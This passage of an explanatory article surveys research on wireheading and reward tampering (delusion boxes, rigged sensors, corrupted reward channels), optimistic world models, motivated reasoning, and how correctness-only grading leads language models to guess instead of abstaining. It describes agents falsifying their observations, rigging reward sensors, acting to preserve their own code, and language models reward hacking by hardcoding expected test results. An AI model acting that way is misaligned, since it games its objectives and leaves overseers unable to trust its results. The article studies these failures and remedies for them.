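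Despite the name of the box, each of these agents can understand what it is doing, and each knows that it wrote the program. The goal-seeking agent's utility depends only on what it observes, so it can take a quick route to the right observations without concluding that it has reached its goal in the outside world. It updates its beliefs correctly throughout, but once it has blinded itself, no new evidence can correct what it believes about the world.

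An agent that can give itself full reward can still lose the ability to do so. Ring and Orseau therefore consider environments that can overwrite the agent's program. In a simple case, where the only possible replacement is a program that always does the same thing and doesn't fake any reward, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose sole aim is to preserve its own code. It can still observe its environment while faking its reward, so it can watch for threats. The prediction-seeking agent also needs information about threats, but it makes prediction errors whenever it looks for them.

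Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and give full proofs only where they can. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent applies only to an ideal version that already knows its environment when it plans, though they expect the learning version to act similarly. The finding also has limited practical use, because people mostly want machines to do particular jobs and, as Hibbard points out, this agent has a very specialized utility function.

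### Computing utility from a world model

Hibbard's own remedy is to compute utility from what the agent believes about the world instead of from what it observes. He gives the example of his dogs, whose happiness matters to him. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film changes what he observes but not this judgement, because he knows films are make-believe.

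An agent of this kind first infers a model q of its environment from its history h of observations and actions. It then works out the utility of each series of internal states z that the model could have gone through, and averages these utilities by probability:

u(h) = Σ over z of P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the environment contains what amounts to a switch, which holds its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts the next position, and it can overwrite its own view of the switch. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, for an average reward of 0.875. If it overwrites what it sees, it can only guess at random and the average falls to 0.5, so it leaves its view alone. In the other example, the agent must match a variable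 that it never observes directly and has to infer from two others. Falsifying its observations of those two would again make its predictions worse.

In both examples the agent needs evidence to choose well, so it behaves as we would expect from Good's theorem. Hibbard notes an exception for fully deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without observing, and its utility function gives it no reason to avoid corrupting its observations.

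The designer has to know something about the environment in advance. A utility function might assign 1 when a man named John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, but the designer must write the function before the agent has learned its model, and the model might contain nothing that matches the description. Hibbard accepts that the method will not work in arbitrary environments, but he expects it to work in the physical world, where designers can make reasonable assumptions about what an agent will find. He offers the two examples as a demonstration and doesn't prove the result for a broad class of agents.

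He proves that an agent will not rewrite its utility function so that it can later gain utility from deluding itself. The agent would judge the rewrite by its present utility function, and the rewrite offers no gain by that measure. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement.

### Reward that may have passed through a distorting function

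Designers often can't write down what they want, and a neural network's internal states may mean nothing to them. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the agent learn its utility function from reward. In their example, a chess judge looks at the board and issues 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The number then passes through a distorting function d, which depends on the state of the agent's sensors:

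observed reward = d(judge's reward)

Normally d changes nothing. If the agent has rigged its sensor, d returns 1 whatever the judge issues.

The agent begins with a probability for each of several possible utility functions and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when it observes a reward. Everitt and Hutter show that the agent still has a reason to falsify the reward, even though the reward is now only evidence.

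Suppose the agent can steer the game to a neutral position or lose. It gives a probability of two thirds to the correct hypothesis, that a loss is worth −1, and one third to the hypothesis that a loss is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent rigs its sensor and loses, it will see a reward of 1, which fits only the hypothesis that a loss is worth 1. The agent judges the plan by the beliefs it will have afterward, so it values the plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0. It therefore rigs the sensor and loses on purpose.

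Everitt and Hutter prove that any agent values each action exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer would if it takes observed reward at face value when updating its beliefs and judges its plans by those beliefs. Treating the reward as evidence therefore doesn't change what the agent does.

They fix this by allowing the agent to take an action only if two predictions of its reward match in every state the action might lead to. One prediction comes from the agent's world model, which includes the state of its sensors, and the other comes from its beliefs about utility, which don't. The rigged loss is ruled out because the world model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, while the beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only 1/3. An honest loss is allowed, but it has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

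With this constraint, the agent can't predict which way an action will move its beliefs about utility on average, a condition that Skyrms's account of learning also requires. In Everitt and Hutter's example, deciding to look inside a fridge shouldn't make someone more confident that it contains milk, although seeing the milk should. Looking while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes breaks the rule, because they know beforehand what they will see.

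They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with either an intact sensor or one of three distortions. The reward maximizer always went to a state whose sensor showed the maximum of 3. The constrained agent chose among the permitted states, which all had intact sensors under most settings.

The designer must supply starting probabilities for the possible utility functions, and these must agree with the world model wherever the sensors are intact. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving them from a few states that are known to be safe. In the simulation, two well-chosen states were enough for ten candidate functions. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and extending it to longer sequences was an open problem. It also assumes that sensors become distorted only if the agent deliberately distorts them, so it doesn't cover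 accidents or tampering by other people. None of the candidate functions should assign value to the sensor reading itself. One that did would fit every observation, rigged or not, and an agent that came to accept it would have an incentive to rig the sensor.

### When the reward is already corrupt

Rewards can also be wrong without any tampering. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent trained on a boat racing game that circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. It also gives the hypothetical example of a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. In the paper's model, each state has a true reward, which the agent is supposed to maximize, and an observed reward, which is the only one it receives.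 An unknown corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one.

If the corruption function could be anything, the agent can't learn the true rewards. Suppose the robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.6 when the robot bakes cakes. The readings may be correct, or each may be 1 minus the true reward, which would make showering worth 0 and baking 0.4. The robot sees the same numbers in both cases, so it behaves the same way. Whatever it does, its true rewards in the two cases add up to 1 per step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

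Everitt and colleagues use this pairing to prove that, without limits on the possible corruption, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Regret is how much less true reward an agent gets than an optimal agent that knows which world it is in.

The problem remains even if at most two states are corrupt, the agent can't get trapped anywhere, and high rewards are common. Everitt and colleagues show that under these conditions, an agent that uses observed reward purely as evidence of true reward, and allows for possible corruption, can still end up with almost the worst possible regret. With ten risky states, this is 0.9 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so if the reading there is too high, no other observation contradicts it. It settles in the state whose reading it takes as the best evidence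 of a high true reward, and that state may be corrupt.

Feedback about states the agent isn't in can solve this problem. Suppose there are two rooms, at most one of which corrupts the feedback received there. The agent reads a reward of 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also both be 1 if the first room is corrupt, or both 0 if the second is. If the agent instead receives feedback about both rooms in each room, and both times reads 0 for the first and 1 for the second, it can rely on these readings, because they could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt.

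More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward from feedback about it received either in a state known to be safe or in more than 2q different states. With q = 2, five states are enough, because at least three will give correct feedback and agree. The household robot could ask a person in the kitchen what showering is worth. Stories could also help, since people can tell them almost anywhere about almost any situation. Watching what a person does is less useful, because the person's choices mainly reveal the value of nearby situations.

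This works only if the corruption depends on where the agent receives the feedback, not on what the feedback is about. A person who wrongly believes the robot belongs in the shower will say so in every room, so five such answers are no better evidence than one.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, for settings where the agent can influence every source of feedback. Their method trains the agent on approval of its actions, but decouples how that approval is collected from how the agent behaves. They report that for a "natural class" of corruption functions, neither the individual training updates nor the policy that training converges to gives the agent an incentive to tamper. The method also worked in complex 3D environments.

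Designers who can't get feedback of this kind can use randomness. A quantilizing agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. This is less risky than always choosing the state with the highest observed reward, which is often corrupt. Everitt and colleagues calculate that if no more than 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and high rewards are plentiful, the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06.

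### Do trained agents seek reward?

The reward-seeking agent with the delusion box calculates how much reward each action will bring, but a trained neural network needn't do this. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents that care about reward for its own sake. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. For example, a reward optimizer whose task is to eat pizza would rather get the reward without the pizza than eat the pizza without the reward.

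Turner argues that reward during training strengthens or weakens whatever computations led to an action. Reward shapes the network, but the network doesn't have to represent reward or aim for it. If the household robot never enters the shower during training, no update favors showering. The robot might then walk past the shower even after learning what the shower does to the sensor. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly without a world model.

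Many of the researchers who replied agreed that reward isn't an agent's goal by definition, but some still expected training to produce reward-seeking agents. They argued that an agent that understands its situation well enough will earn more by pursuing reward than by doing the task wherever the two differ, so training should favor pursuing reward. Another reply was that an agent could come out of early training aiming for completed tasks, reward or both, because the two usually occur together at that stage. Agents that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward do aim for reward, though other agents may not.

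*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the target states that an agent tries to bring about from the success metrics that guide its learning. If training stops before deployment, the agent still pursues its target states but no longer learns new ones. People, and any agents that keep learning, do both at once. A reward can therefore determine which target states an agent learns to pursue without being one of them.

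Language models complicate the argument because they are trained on text about reward and reward-seeking machines before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since said that this is one reason he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model almost never rewrote its own reward function, even though training had nudged it toward doing so.

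Language models often engage in reward hacking, for example by writing the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem. One critic takes this as proof that they optimize reward. Turner replies that finding an unintended way to pass a test is different from aiming for the reward signal. The behaviour alone doesn't show which view is right, since a model that aimed only to pass the test would do the same thing.

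If Turner is right, there is less reason to expect a trained agent to seek out a delusion box, but corrupt rewards would still be a problem. If the household robot stumbles into the shower once during training, the high reward reading reinforces whatever brought it there, even if the robot has no concept of reward.

### Reward as evidence of value

A proposal by the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, applies the idea of reward as evidence to people and animals. In standard reinforcement learning, reward both updates the agent's estimates and is what the agent tries to maximize. Its first role is easy to see in temporal-difference learning, in which the agent corrects its estimate V of a situation's value by the error

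δ = r + V(next situation) − V(present situation)

A mouse hears a sound and then gets some cheese, which is a reward of 1. It expected no reward, so its prediction error is 1, and it learns to value the sound as a sign of something good.

If the reward signal were also what the mouse ultimately wanted, its best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced the signal. De Font-Reaulx finds this implausible as an account of people, who see compulsive phone scrolling as a problem and can resist it on reflection. If reward is instead the satisfaction of goals a person has acquired, it is unclear how the person learned those goals.

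De Font-Reaulx therefore treats the brain's reward signals as evidence of what he calls basic value, which is what the mind tries to maximize. He compares this to vision, where signals from the retina inform a person's sense of distance but aren't what that sense is about. Other information can also change an estimate of value. For example, someone may want a donut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. On this view, a person who artificially stimulates their own reward signals is producing misleading evidence, which they can discount like an optical illusion once they know where it came from. He concludes that a rational agent that tries to maximize basic value wouldn't wirehead.

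Work on artificial agents suggests that this conclusion needs further conditions. Everitt and Hutter's unconstrained chess player treats reward as evidence but still rigs its sensor, because it updates as if the reading were uncorrupted. The agent that allows for corruption can still fail, because it cannot tell which readings are corrupt. De Font-Reaulx himself requires that the evidence not be systematically misleading. If basic value were healthy eating and the reward signal tracked sugar, the agent's estimates would not converge on the truth however much it ate. People can correct for an optical illusion partly because they can check it with a ruler, and an agent would need a comparable way to check its rewards.

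It is also unclear what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes an estimate of it accurate. He imagines a man, Kurt, who spends his life maximizing holiness. That aim can fully explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing is holy, but then it is hard to say what his reward signals are evidence of. The question is easier for an artificial agent with a job to do, because its designers usually intend the reward to measure something, and the agent can ask them what it is.

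## How reward can bias an agent's model of the world

The agents with the delusion box falsified what they observed. An agent can expect too much reward even when all its observations are accurate. The bias then comes from how the agent turns observations into predictions or how it chooses among those predictions.

Most designs keep reward away from the world model by training the model and the policy for different purposes. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual cycle. Developers fit the world model to the agent's recorded experience by maximum likelihood, choosing the settings that make the recorded outcomes most probable. They train only the policy for reward, using the model's predictions, as in Dreamer. The agent then collects more data. If a door opened on 20 out of 100 pushes, the model estimates a 20 percent chance that a push will open it,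 regardless of how much reward is behind the door.

### One objective for the model and the policy

With this separation, a model can fit the record well and still make a small mistake where it matters, so a more accurate model doesn't always produce a better policy. One response is value equivalence, which requires only that the model give the right values. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) go further in *Mismatched No More*, training the model and the policy to increase the same number, a lower bound on the logarithm of the policy's expected return.

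The model that best serves this objective is usually not the accurate one. Write p for the true probability of a trajectory, which is a whole sequence of situations and actions, and R for its return, or total reward. The best model gives the trajectory the probability

q = p × R / (sum of p × R over all trajectories)

Suppose a robot reaching for a cup grasps it with probability 0.2, for a return of 10, and misses with probability 0.8, for a return of 1. A model trained on these attempts, each weighted by its return, predicts a grasp with probability 2 / (2 + 0.8), or about 0.71. Every recorded attempt was real, but the model predicts success at more than three times its true rate because successful attempts have higher returns and so get more weight.

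A policy that took these predictions at face value would expect a return of 7.4, when the true average is 2.8. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid this by correcting the reward. Leaving out the terms for discounting, the corrected reward is

log R + log(p / q)

For a grasp, this is log 10 + log(0.2 / 0.71) = log 2.8. For a miss, it is log 1 + log(0.8 / 0.29) = log 2.8. The correction exactly cancels the model's overestimate of success, so both outcomes give the logarithm of the true average return. An accurate model would give a bound of log 1.6, and a model certain of success would give log 2. All three are valid lower bounds, but only the return-weighted model's bound equals the true value.

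Because p is unknown, the agent has to estimate the correction. Eysenbach and colleagues train a separate network, a classifier, to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones. If the classifier assigns probability C to a transition being real, then C / (1 − C) estimates p / q. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is as good as the data allow.

The full method worked in small grid worlds. In one, random drift was equally likely to push the agent in any direction, but the learned model predicted drift toward the goal. The agent solved the task faster than one that learned from a correct model.

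On larger simulated robotics tasks, the correction hurt performance because it discouraged the agent from exploring places where the model was inaccurate. The scaled-up version therefore dropped the correction and trained the policy on plain reward, but kept the optimistic model. In one task, the model predicted that a puck would move toward the robot's arm before the arm had touched it. The agent still performed about as well as Janner and colleagues' method on three locomotion tasks and better on four manipulation tasks, so an optimistic model can evidently train a good policy. Without the correction, however, the method does not adjust for the model's tendency to predict success too often.

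### Choosing the highest estimate

An agent can overestimate reward even if its model has no reward term. Suppose it has ten options, each truly worth 0, and its estimate of each has an independent random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages 1.54. This overestimate, which researchers call maximization bias, rises to an average of about 2.5 with 100 options.

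An overestimate of one situation's value can spread to the situations that lead to it, because many reinforcement learners estimate a situation's value from the action that looks best in the next one.

A double estimator removes the bias in this example. The agent makes two independent sets of estimates, uses one set to choose an option, and takes that option's value from the other. Errors in the second set don't affect the choice, so the estimated value averages 0, which is correct. However, the agent has to gather more data or divide its existing data between the two sets.

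Eysenbach and colleagues use a more cautious method, in which the agent keeps two value estimates and learns from the lower one. If the agent with ten options took the lower of two independent estimates for each option before choosing, it would overestimate the value of its choice by about 0.67 on average instead of 1.54. But it would underestimate any option considered on its own by 0.56 on average.

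### Planning into the model's errors

Training a policy inside a world model favors plans whose reward the model overestimates. If the model is right about 999 plans but wrongly predicts a huge reward for one more, training will lead the policy to that plan.

Eysenbach and colleagues produced this failure in a grid world with walls. They made the model give the same predictions for every cell in a three-by-three block. Near a wall, it averaged blocked cells with open ones and so predicted some chance of moving through the wall. Without the correction, the agent kept trying to move through the wall and never reached the goal. The correction used a classifier to detect the unrealistic predictions and reduce the reward near walls, so the agent went around them.

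Longer predictions give a policy more errors to exploit. If each predicted step has a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that every step is right is 86 percent for 15 steps, 13 percent for 200, and less than 1 percent for 500.

Janner and colleagues therefore use short rollouts, which are sequences of predicted steps, and start them from situations the agent has actually visited. They also train an ensemble of networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the recorded data, and pick one at random for each predicted step. The networks are more likely to disagree where data are scarce, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit one network's mistake.

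On a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, the best results came from increasing the length of rollouts in the learned model from 1 step to 15 during training. Using 1-step rollouts throughout preserved much of the benefit, while 200-step rollouts did worse and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. The model's predicted returns for the trained Hopper policy closely tracked the real ones. Across the tasks, the model tended to predict too little reward, so training inside a learned model doesn't have to produce overly optimistic predictions.

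### Why some optimism can help

An agent that acts on an overly optimistic prediction often discovers its mistake. For example, a robot that expects a doorway where there is only a wall runs into the wall, records the collision and corrects its model. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* argues that this correction can take a long time if a wishful agent seeks out observations that confirm its beliefs. An agent that is too pessimistic about an option, however, avoids it and so may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

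Suppose a delivery robot knows that road A gets it to its destination 60 percent of the time and that road B does so either 80 or 40 percent of the time. The true figure for B is 80, but the robot's first two trips on B fail. Two failures have a probability of 0.36 if B works 40 percent of the time and 0.04 if it works 80 percent. Using maximum likelihood, the robot therefore settles on 40 percent and takes road A from then on. Its later trips are consistent with its model but provide no evidence about B.

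Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, trace this problem to control theory of the 1970s and describe a solution that Kumar and Becker published in 1982, reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation. After t observations, the agent chooses the model that maximizes

α(t) × (best return possible under the model) + (1/t) × (sum of the log probabilities of the observations)

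The weight α(t) controls how much the promise of reward counts relative to fit to the data. It must shrink to zero, but more slowly than 1/t, so that t × α(t) keeps growing. Kumar and Becker proved that, under these conditions, the model converges to the truth and the policy to an optimal one, in the sense of averages over time.

The robot's choice of road shows why both conditions matter. If a successful trip has a return of 1, the average return is 0.8 under the optimistic model, in which B works 80 percent of the time, and 0.6 under the other model, from taking A. After multiplying the formula by t, the reward term favors the optimistic model by 0.2 × t × α(t), while the two failures favor the other model by log 9, or about 2.2. If α(t) is 1/√t, the reward term exceeds 2.2 after about 121 trips, and the robot tries B again. If α(t) is 1/t, the reward term stays at 0.2 and the robot never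 tries B again.

A weight that doesn't shrink can permanently outweigh the evidence. Suppose B really works only 40 percent of the time. Each trip on B counts against the optimistic model by 0.38 on average, but a constant weight of 2 adds 0.4 in its favor, so the robot can stay on the worse road forever. With a weight of 1/√t, the robot would take B on only about 50 of its first 10,000 trips.

### Optimistic World Models

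Mete and colleagues apply the idea to DreamerV3, a later version of the Dreamer agent. They add a training term that makes the model assign a higher probability to a transition when it leads to more reward than the agent expected, and a lower probability when it leads to less. Policies learn from reward in the same way, but here the term changes the model's predictions about the environment, whose behavior the agent can't choose. A second term keeps the predictions from becoming too narrow.

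The optimistic agent was tested on Atari100K, a set of 26 video games that allows about two hours of play per game. On a human-normalized scale, where random play scores 0 percent and a human player scores 100 percent, its mean score was 152.68 percent, compared with 97.45 percent for DreamerV3.

The optimistic agent has a higher mean score than DreamerV3, but the median, calculated from the published average scores for each game, is about 22.9 percent for both. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 97 percent of the gain in the mean. Without them, the means are 72 percent for the optimistic agent and 70 percent for DreamerV3. In Krull, the average score doubled, but the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, fell from 8,737 to 7,213, so a few exceptional runs produced the apparent improvement. The gain in Up N Down is more convincing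 because its interquartile mean rose from 14,107 to 69,470.

Optimism should help most where rewards are rare, and some results support this. In Private Eye, a game where an agent can play for a long time without scoring, the optimistic agent earned nearly twice DreamerV3's average score after 40 million samples. It also outperformed DreamerV3 on two simulated control tasks with sparse rewards.

These scores don't measure whether the model's predictions stayed accurate. An agent can score higher because better exploration made its model more accurate, or because false predictions happened to lead it to good actions. Kumar and Becker's proof doesn't establish accuracy here either, because the main experiments kept the weight constant at 0.0001 instead of letting it shrink. Mete and colleagues acknowledge that a constant weight is probably too simple, and they have not proved that their neural-network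 version converges. On one of the sparse control tasks, a weight of 0.1 led to poor performance.

An agent can also explore optimistically without training its model on reward. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) describes a model fitted to data that predicts a range for each outcome. The planner may assume the most favorable outcome within that range. For example, if the model predicts that a push will move a box between 0.8 and 1.2 meters, and the goal is to move it as far as possible, the planner can assume 1.2. More data narrows the range, so the planner can be less optimistic.

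In one test, an agent had to swing up a pendulum but lost reward for each movement. Agents that planned for the average outcome left it hanging, while the optimistic planner swung it up reliably. Optimistic planning needs predicted ranges that contain the true outcome, and neural networks often need recalibration to provide them.

Mete and colleagues note that the two approaches are mathematically close. One limits how far the optimistic model can depart from the best-fitting one, and the other penalizes the departure. The difference is still important for an agent's beliefs, because Curi and colleagues keep the fitted model separate from the optimistic plan, so the agent can explore road B without having to believe B is better.

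### Reward acting on human beliefs

People also tend to believe what they would like to be true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander speculated that this might be reinforcement learning applied to the wrong part of the mind.

Alexander infers that reward doesn't train perception in the way it trains behaviour. If it did, the visual system would learn not to recognize lions, because seeing one is unpleasant. Opening a tax bill is less clear-cut, because it is partly an action and partly a way of finding something out. If reward influences even a small part of that process, a person could learn not to look. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a poor person who can feel better either by earning more or by deciding that poverty is virtuous. If both bring the same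 reward, changing the belief is easier.

In Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, on Astral Codex Ten, several readers objected that reward should teach people to see lions, since being eaten is much worse than being frightened. On this view, wishful beliefs survive where the consequences are slow to arrive, as with taxes. Alexander replied that he could check an investment's price every day for decades without selling, and a rising price would always feel better, yet he wouldn't start to see a falling price as a rising one.

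Another reader, who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, proposed that a thought gets attention in proportion to its probability of being right multiplied by its value if right. Eysenbach and colleagues' model uses the same product. With the robot's numbers, the unlikely grasp would get two and a half times as much attention as the likely miss.

Some experiments find that desire affects how people handle evidence. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, participants stopped gathering data sooner when they concluded that they were in the situation they wanted, and they needed a smaller share of the samples to support that conclusion. According to a computational model, they started closer to the desired conclusion and also gave favorable samples more weight. More evidence can correct a biased starting point, but it can make the bias worse if a person keeps giving favorable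 evidence too much weight. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* finds that people learn more from outcomes that favor the choice they have made. This bias may have advantages, as *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* argues.

Psychologists disagree about whether people generally respond more to good news than to bad. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, 27 participants changed their beliefs less after bad news than after good news, although under Bayes' rule they should have changed them more. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* found no significant difference among 109 people, of whom 43 percent responded more to good news and 48 percent to bad. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* defends the effect against earlier criticism that it is unlikely outside special groups such as sports fans.

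Even a reliable effect wouldn't establish Alexander's explanation. People may instead deceive themselves because sincere believers are more persuasive, which would produce similar behaviour. Alexander accepts that persuasion could explain why such a bias evolved, but thinks reinforcement learning could explain how the brain produces it. Researchers can study the question more directly in language models, because they control the rewards. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) examines motivated reasoning that reinforcement learning induces in these models.

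## How training on graded answers makes language models overconfident

Suppose a language model has to give, on a test, the birthday of someone who never appeared in its training text. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If the test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess earns about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model therefore lowers its average score whenever it says "I don't know" to a question where a guess has some chance of being right.

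Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this incentive helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In their account, the first stage of training produces these errors, and developers' grading then discourages models from saying "I don't know."

### Errors from pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The model can repeat falsehoods that the text contains. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model should be expected to make errors even if all of the text is true.

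Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "judged true" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The proof shows that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

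The fraction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's own text and the training text score above that probability. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

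Judging is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, but a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen, because birthdays have no pattern. For such arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear at all, just as a butterfly collector who has caught many species only once can expect that many others are still uncaught.

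A model can also be badly suited to a pattern that does exist. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The model processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that it is, because they prove that for any list of models that a computer could generate, there is a set of correct answers on which every model makes at least one error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of Kalai and colleagues' work, argues that it isn't, because models can abstain. The two sides define hallucination differently. Mohsin,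 Umer and colleagues count any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", and they choose the correct answers to contradict each model in turn. Their theorem limits what models can answer correctly, but it doesn't prevent them from saying "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer.

### Why grading keeps the errors

Later stages of training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. However, developers choose between models partly by their test scores, and Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

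*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but o4-mini would rank first because its accuracy is slightly higher.

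Correctness-only training creates the same incentive, because abstaining never scores higher than a wrong answer. In the earlier example of eight answers to one prompt, two of them right, an "I don't know" among the other six would get the same −0.58 as a wrong answer, so the update would make it less likely. If none of the eight is right, they all score the same and the reward doesn't change the model.

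This argument shows what the scoring favors, but not how much of a particular model's guessing comes from its developer's pursuit of high scores. Models differ a good deal. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the percentage of the questions a model failed to answer correctly that it answered wrongly. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, all released in 2026. Developers evidently have some control over how often their models guess when they don't know the answer.

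### Announcing the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each test question. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points (the 2025 version misprints this as 2). A model with an 80 percent chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, while one with a 70 percent chance can expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain.

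Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and several national exams do it. The new parts are stating the penalty in the question and doing so in the main benchmarks, where most developers look. Stating the penalty lets a single model do best under any penalty by adjusting how readily it answers, whereas if the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer does best under some penalties and one that rarely declines does best under others.

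The 2026 version tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a safeguard, which made it answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer aiming for accuracy would leave it out. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

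Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 percent of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions set 75 percent as the threshold for answering.

Some developers have also penalized wrong answers during training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods. TruthRL subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile when the model is more than 50 percent confident. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. A model trained with one fixed penalty learns one confidence threshold for answering, which may not suit every use.

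### Do models apply the threshold?

A stated threshold helps only if the model compares it with a reasonable estimate of its own chance of being right. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested this on 12 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

At a threshold of 75 percent, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent should have made the models abstain more, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence, as when a model declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. One checkpoint made such inconsistent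 decisions on 40 percent of the questions.

The models might have been unable to estimate how likely they were to be right, so Moon put a candidate answer and its chance of being correct in the prompt, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

These are small models, and the four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose. But larger models also apply thresholds loosely. Moon cites Kumaran and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions when told to abstain only if its confidence was below 10 percent. If an evaluation reports only how often a model abstains, readers could therefore mistake a response to the prompt's wording for good judgement about what the model knows.

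### What correctness-only training does to confidence

Ma and colleagues measured the confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, before and after training on mathematics problems that graded only correctness. During training, the model's average token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally confident in all its answers.

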